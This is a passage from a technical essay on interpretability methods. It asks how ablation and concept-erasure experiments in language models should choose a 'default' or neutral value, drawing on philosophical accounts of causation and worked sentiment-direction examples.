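The case that these experiments miss causes is stronger for backups than for redundant components that act together. Mueller acknowledges that nobody has yet demonstrated this second kind of redundancy in a large language model. When several components push a score in the same direction, their effects usually add up, so each still makes a measurable difference.

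### Networks trained with parts missing

Some training methods remove parts of a network. Dropout sets randomly chosen activations to zero at each training step. LayerDrop skips whole layers at random, and LayerSkip skips later layers more often than earlier ones, while also training the model to make predictions from its intermediate layers. In networks trained this way, later layers have already received zeros during training.

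Zero ablation doesn't exactly match dropout, because the usual version of dropout enlarges the remaining activations to keep the expected total the same. Suppose ten activations are each 9, for a sum of 90, and dropout removes one in ten on average. In a typical training step, one becomes 0 and the other nine become 10, so the sum is still 90. If we zero one activation in the finished network, the others stay at 9 and the sum is 81. Later layers received zeros during training, but usually alongside larger values than they receive under zero ablation.

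Skipping a layer is closer to ablation, because it has the same effect as setting every write in the layer to zero. If the network then performs much worse, we can be more confident that it lost something useful.

Frequent zeros in training don't by themselves make zero a default, however. A hospital that cuts its main power once a month to test its generators is prepared for power cuts, but having power is still its normal state. If Menzies's K is the network during training, a missing layer is a regular part of how it works, but if K is the finished network answering questions, every layer is normally present. For Hall and Hitchcock, the default depends on how the network behaves when undisturbed, so the frequency of zeros in training doesn't matter.

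Training with parts missing may also encourage backups, since a network that still works without any one layer makes fewer errors during such training. Wang and colleagues suggested that dropout explained the backup heads they found in GPT-2 small. But the Chinchilla model showed self-repair even though it was trained without dropout or layer skipping. McGrath and colleagues take this to refute the suggestion, though it shows only that self-repair doesn't require dropout, which could still increase it. They also speculate that training may sometimes break components by accident, which would encourage backups in the same way. If deliberately removing components during training does create more backups, zero ablation becomes less likely to disrupt later layers in such a network, but more likely to make an important component look dispensable.

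## Defaults for concepts instead of raw activations

A vector of several thousand numbers may have no value that means "off", but the concept it represents might. For example, a sentence either contains a negation or doesn't, and "negation is absent" seems a natural default even if no neuron is off while the network processes the sentence. Nobody seems to have stated this proposal in the philosophers' terms, so we have to apply their definitions to concepts ourselves.

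### From activations to a few variables

We first need a way to translate activations into statements like "negation is absent". Causal abstraction does this by matching a network with a much simpler causal model. For each variable in the simple model, we choose a group of activations and a function that computes the variable's value from them. For example, a variable N might be 1 if a sentence contains a negation and 0 if it doesn't, and the function would compute N from part of the residual stream.

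The match also has to hold under intervention. If we change the activations, run the network and translate the result, we should get the same result as when we make the corresponding change in the simple model. The network that adds three digits passes this test if overwriting its stored sum always changes the output by the correct amount.

The function usually gives the same result for many vectors, so N = 0 corresponds to a region of activations, which need not include the zero vector. Geiger and colleagues studied networks that had to decide whether one sentence follows from another. Each sentence had a slot for "does not", which held a placeholder if the sentence had no negation. The placeholder doesn't change the sentence's meaning, but the network still attends to it, so the absence of a negation can have its own activations.

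### Erased and absent

Geiger and colleagues also use causal abstraction to describe ablation. Their simple model has three variables: the network's input, its output, and a variable Z that is 1 if someone has erased a certain concept and 0 otherwise. The output is the usual one when Z is 0 and shows a specified failure when Z is 1, such as inaccurate captions for pictures of dogs. The ablation succeeds if it produces this failure and leaves other behavior unchanged.

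Z has an obvious default of 0, which means that nobody has intervened. But this is a default for the experiment rather than for the concept, since Z is 0 for pictures of both dogs and cats. Geiger and colleagues observe that their model has no variable for the concept or its possible values. They say that ablation studies are meant to determine whether a network uses a concept, and don't describe how the network uses it.

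To give the concept a default, we have to add a variable D, which is 1 if the picture shows a dog and 0 if it doesn't. Setting Z to 1 is like blacking out the answer to "Do you smoke?" on a form, whereas setting D to 0 is like ticking "no". Zero ablation, mean ablation and deleting a direction can all count as setting Z to 1, but none of them necessarily sets D to 0.

### Neutral texts at 4, positive texts at 9

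Suppose that one direction in the residual stream carries information about tone. Let s be the stream's coordinate along this direction. Neutral texts have an s of about 4, and positive texts about 9. Suppose also that later layers turn s into a score that favors the word "great" over "terrible":

score = 2s − 8

neutral text: s = 4, score 0
positive text: s = 9, score 10
zero ablation: s = 0, score −8

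If we set s to 0 on a glowing review, the network favors "terrible" by 8. No neutral or positive text has this effect, so we have replaced the positive tone with something else rather than removed it. If we set s to 4, the score is 0, as it is for a neutral text. So 4 is the value that represents the absence of a positive tone.

A simple threshold classifier could miss this. If we call a text positive when s is above 6.5, the midpoint, then both 0 and 4 count as "not positive". The simple model predicts a score of 0 for any text that isn't positive, but the network gives −8 when s is set to 0. The two therefore don't match under intervention, even though the classifier is right about every real text in the example.

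Hitchcock's principle TC also supports 4 as the default of s. If the default of s is 4 and the default score is 0, the causal network connecting s to the score is self-contained, and the positive tone is a token cause of the score of 10. If the default of s is 0, the score is −8, a deviant value, when s takes its default, so the network isn't self-contained and TC doesn't apply.

The effect of inserting the neutral value also doesn't depend on where we put the zero point or how we rotate the stream. Zero ablation does depend on the zero point, but mean ablation depends on neither, so this property alone doesn't show that the neutral value is better than the mean.

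### What concept erasure inserts

Concept erasure tries to remove information about a concept from a vector while changing the vector as little as possible. *LEACE* (2023) gives a formula for doing this. It proves that a linear classifier, which uses only a weighted sum of the coordinates, cannot detect the concept if and only if all classes of text have the same average vector. The formula moves every class average to the average of the whole dataset, which does not change.

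If half our texts have an s of 4 and half have 9, the overall average is 6.5, so the formula sets s to 6.5 on every text. But any constant would hide the difference between the two kinds of text. The constants differ in how much they change the activations:

| Value inserted | Change to neutral texts | Change to positive texts | Average squared change |
|---|---|---|---|
| **0** | 4 | 9 | 48.5 |
| **4 (neutral)** | 0 | 5 | 12.5 |
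| **6.5 (overall average)** | 2.5 | 2.5 | 6.25 |

The formula minimizes the average squared change, so it selects the overall average. But an s of 6.5 gives a score of 5, so even a neutral text now makes the network favor "great". If 80% of the texts were neutral, the average would be 5 instead of 6.5, although neutral texts would still be at 4. Preserving the average avoids the arbitrary zero point, but the average depends on the mix of texts and need not be the neutral value.

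*MidSteer* (Gaintseva, Stepanov and colleagues, 2026) treats a concept as present (1) or absent (0) and takes the difference between the average activations in the two cases as the concept's direction. A common way to erase the concept is to set the coordinate along this direction to zero. The paper proves that this is the least disruptive linear erasure if the activations average zero, vary equally in every direction, and are uncorrelated with each other. In our example the average is 6.5, so the guarantee doesn't apply.

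They also analyze an operation that reverses the coordinate's sign, which is meant to replace a concept with its absence. Applied directly, it turns 9 into −9. The improved version reflects each value around the overall average. With equal numbers of neutral and positive texts, it turns 9 into exactly 4, the neutral value, but it also turns neutral texts into positive ones. If 80% of the texts are neutral, it turns 9 into 1 instead of 4.

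Even after erasure, the network may still have access to the concept. *LEACE* concerns linear classifiers, and *Erasing the Wrong Thing* (2026) notes that nonlinear ones may still recover what LEACE removes. For example, suppose every neutral text has an s of 6.5, while half the positive texts have 4 and half have 9. Both classes average 6.5, so no linear classifier can use s to separate them, but a rule based on the distance between s and 6.5 separates them perfectly. A transformer's neurons are nonlinear, so they could in principle apply such a rule.

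### Where neutral texts lie

Real networks have directions that track sentiment. Tigges, Hollinsworth and colleagues (2023), in *Linear Representations of Sentiment in Large Language Models*, found one in GPT-2 small using 30 positive and 30 negative adjectives. To see what the direction meant in ordinary text, they divided its range into 20 equal intervals and sampled 20 tokens from each. GPT-4 labeled most tokens at one end negative, most at the other end positive, and most in the middle neutral.

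Neutral is therefore a middle value here, with deviations on both sides. *Negative Before Positive* (2026) reports a compatible result for three small models. Adding a "good news" direction to 50 neutral prompts made the models' valence (how positive or negative they lean) more positive on average, and subtracting it shifted 70% to 84% of the prompts towards negative.

We also have to distinguish the absence of a sentiment from its opposite. In GPT-2 small, the word "doubt" in "Don't doubt it" starts out negative on the sentiment direction and becomes positive after several layers. With one way of finding the direction, 96% of 27 such examples changed sign. So putting "not" before a word moves it past neutral to the opposite sentiment, and we can't find the absence of a positive tone by negating a positive text.

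The middle of this direction isn't always neutral either. Tigges and colleagues also found a direction for words that carry any sentiment, good or bad. If x is that direction and y is the one from negative to positive, then a positive direction, p = x + y, and a negative direction, n = x − y, describe the same facts as x and y. Tigges and colleagues conclude that there is no well-defined difference between having one two-ended sentiment direction and having separate positive and negative directions.

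The choice affects the default, though. Suppose p, which is x + y, represents a positive word, and we remove y. This leaves x, which equals half of p plus half of n, so the representation is now an even mixture of positive and negative rather than neutral. To make it neutral, we would have to remove x as well.

Choi and Weber (2026), in *Latent Structure of Affective Representations in Large Language Models*, describe a similar layout in Gemma 2 9B and Mistral 7B. They trained classifiers to distinguish the activations for pairs of emotions, then mapped the emotions so that those easier to distinguish are further apart. The map is roughly V-shaped, with neutral near the point and positive and negative emotions along the two arms. It resembles a map from psychology whose axes are how pleasant and how intense an emotion is.

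In such a layout, an average can be far from neutral. If neutral is at (0, 0), joy at (1, 1) and sadness at (−1, 1), the average of the three is about (0, 0.67), which is fairly intense but neither pleasant nor unpleasant. Choi and Weber chose to place neutral at the origin of their maps, since the distances between emotions don't determine where zero is. They used only texts whose emotion the model named correctly (about 19% of all texts for Gemma and 14% for Mistral), so the shape may be less clear on other texts.

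Experiments that remove a sentiment direction show that networks use it. Tigges and colleagues ablated the direction everywhere in Pythia 2.8B, and its accuracy on film reviews it had previously classified perfectly fell to 62%. Removing random directions changed accuracy by less than one percent. *Nine Emotion Centroids* (2026) reports that setting a sentiment direction to zero at every layer and token position reduced sentiment accuracy in all three language models tested, while zeroing random directions reduced it by at most 0.88 percentage points.

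These results don't show that the altered reviews became neutral to the network. When the only answers are "positive" and "negative", a network that can't detect sentiment and one that calls everything negative both score about 50% on a balanced test. A better test of a concept default would allow the answer "neutral", insert the average value from neutral texts, and check whether the network answers "neutral".

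### Who chooses the neutral texts

An investigator who wants to insert a neutral value has to decide which texts are neutral. Suppose s averages 4 on encyclopedia articles and 5.5 on lukewarm reviews. The score is 10 for a positive text, 0 for the articles and 3 for the reviews. The positive tone therefore contributes 10 relative to the articles or 7 relative to the reviews, and both figures are correct.

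Using tokens that have no sentiment of their own doesn't solve this problem. Tigges and colleagues found that activations at commas represent the sentiment of the phrases before them, and that ablating the sentiment direction at commas alone reduced accuracy by 18%. The activation at a comma in a glowing review would therefore make a poor neutral baseline.

Recent studies of emotion choose different defaults. In *Emotion Concepts and their Function in a Large Language Model*, Sofroniew, Kauvar and colleagues (2026) had Claude Sonnet 4.5 write stories about 171 emotions. To get the vector for one emotion, they averaged the activations for its stories and subtracted the average across emotions. If we measure activations from that average, zero represents a typical emotional story, not one without emotion. Including more sad emotions would have shifted the zero point toward sadness.

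They then cleaned the vectors by removing the main directions along which activations on neutral transcripts vary. *Do Language Models Feel the Sentiment?* (2026) describes a similar procedure with 12,810 neutral examples, and warns that it may also discard information about sentiment. *Language Models Act on Hidden Valence* (2026) uses 96 neutral passages both to clean a vector and to decide how strongly to add it to the stream. Neutral texts help define the intervention in all three studies, but each team had to decide what to count as neutral.

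The objection applies to the concept as well as the texts, because the investigator chooses both. Someone interested in emotional restraint could say that it is present in neutral texts and absent in positive ones. The value that represents absence would then be 9 instead of 4, even though the network and its equations are the same.

We could try letting an algorithm choose the concepts. Sparse dictionaries recode a dense vector as a combination of learned directions, most of which have a coefficient of zero, so zero seems to be the off value for each coefficient. But setting all the coefficients to zero usually reconstructs a learned offset, not the zero vector.

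A defender of concept defaults can reply that Hitchcock and Hall already let the level of analysis and the context help determine defaults, as with the living body and the rock in a sealed room. Choosing a concept is like choosing to study a body as a physiologist would. Much of what we find after making that choice depends on the network. For example, we can't decide that encyclopedia articles will have an s of 4, or that inserting 4 will bring the score to 0.

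This reply is reasonable but incomplete, because it doesn't decide between a positive tone and restraint. According to Hitchcock, once we have chosen a level of analysis, we can use a theory to identify which states persist by themselves. We need something similar for concepts, and one candidate is the value a network computes before it has any relevant evidence. Suppose s stays near 4 while the network reads "The film, which opened on Friday, was" and rises to 9 only when it reaches "wonderful". Then 4 is the undisturbed value and praise disturbs it, whichever label we use.

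However, the value of s without evidence might differ from its neutral value. After the heading "Five-star review:", s might already be 7, because most such reviews are positive. The starting value would then reflect the tone that usually follows rather than an absence of tone. Someone could still call 7 the default, but in the sense of what is expected, as the church bell is expected to ring at noon.

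### Concepts with no absence

Some concepts have several values, none of which is the absence of something. An English noun in a sentence is usually either singular or plural, and neither is the absence of the other. Similarly, a day that isn't Tuesday could be any of six others. If a network arranged the days evenly around a circle, as in Nanda's two-neuron example, the average of their representations would not correspond to any day.

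We can avoid the need for a default by naming the alternative. Suppose we tell a network that today is Tuesday and ask what day it will be in three days. We then replace its representation of Tuesday with its representation of Monday, taken from another prompt. If the answer changes from Friday to Thursday, the network answered "Friday" because we told it Tuesday rather than Monday. This test is called an interchange intervention, and it doesn't require us to decide which day is normal.

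The answer can depend on which alternative we consider. If a network outputs that a bank is open, the fact that the day is Tuesday rather than Sunday may explain the output, but the fact that it is Tuesday rather than Wednesday doesn't. We had no reason to prefer one comparison over another in Hall's world of four colors, but someone who asks why the bank is open usually has in mind a day when it would have been closed.

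Some methods for changing a network's behavior also specify both values. Gaintseva and colleagues extend their method from erasing a concept to switching one concept for another, and in its most general form it makes the switch in only one direction. To replace one concept with another while changing everything else as little as possible, we have to specify the new concept, but not what having neither would be like.

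A concept can still have a default when it is never absent, as with grammatical number in verbs. *Analysing Neural Language Models* (2019) examined how an older, recurrent language model chooses between singular and plural verbs. Plural verbs received most of their support from a plural noun, while singular verbs also received strong support from words that have no number. Singular therefore acted as the model's default, and a plural verb needed explicit evidence from the subject.

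This default resembles a two-way selector with a spring that returns it to the left when nobody is holding it, because singular isn't an off state. It also fits Hall's test better than most of the defaults we have considered for concepts, because "nothing acts on it" can mean that no word gives evidence of a plural. But the result comes from one older model, so we can't assume that transformers have the same default. Even if they don't, "singular rather than plural" is still a clear comparison.

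Naming an alternative also can't fully replace defaults. It specifies what to insert, but it doesn't solve preemption or explain why people judge two cases differently when their equations and named alternatives match. Even Gallow's theory, which names an alternative, needs a ranking of values from most to least default.
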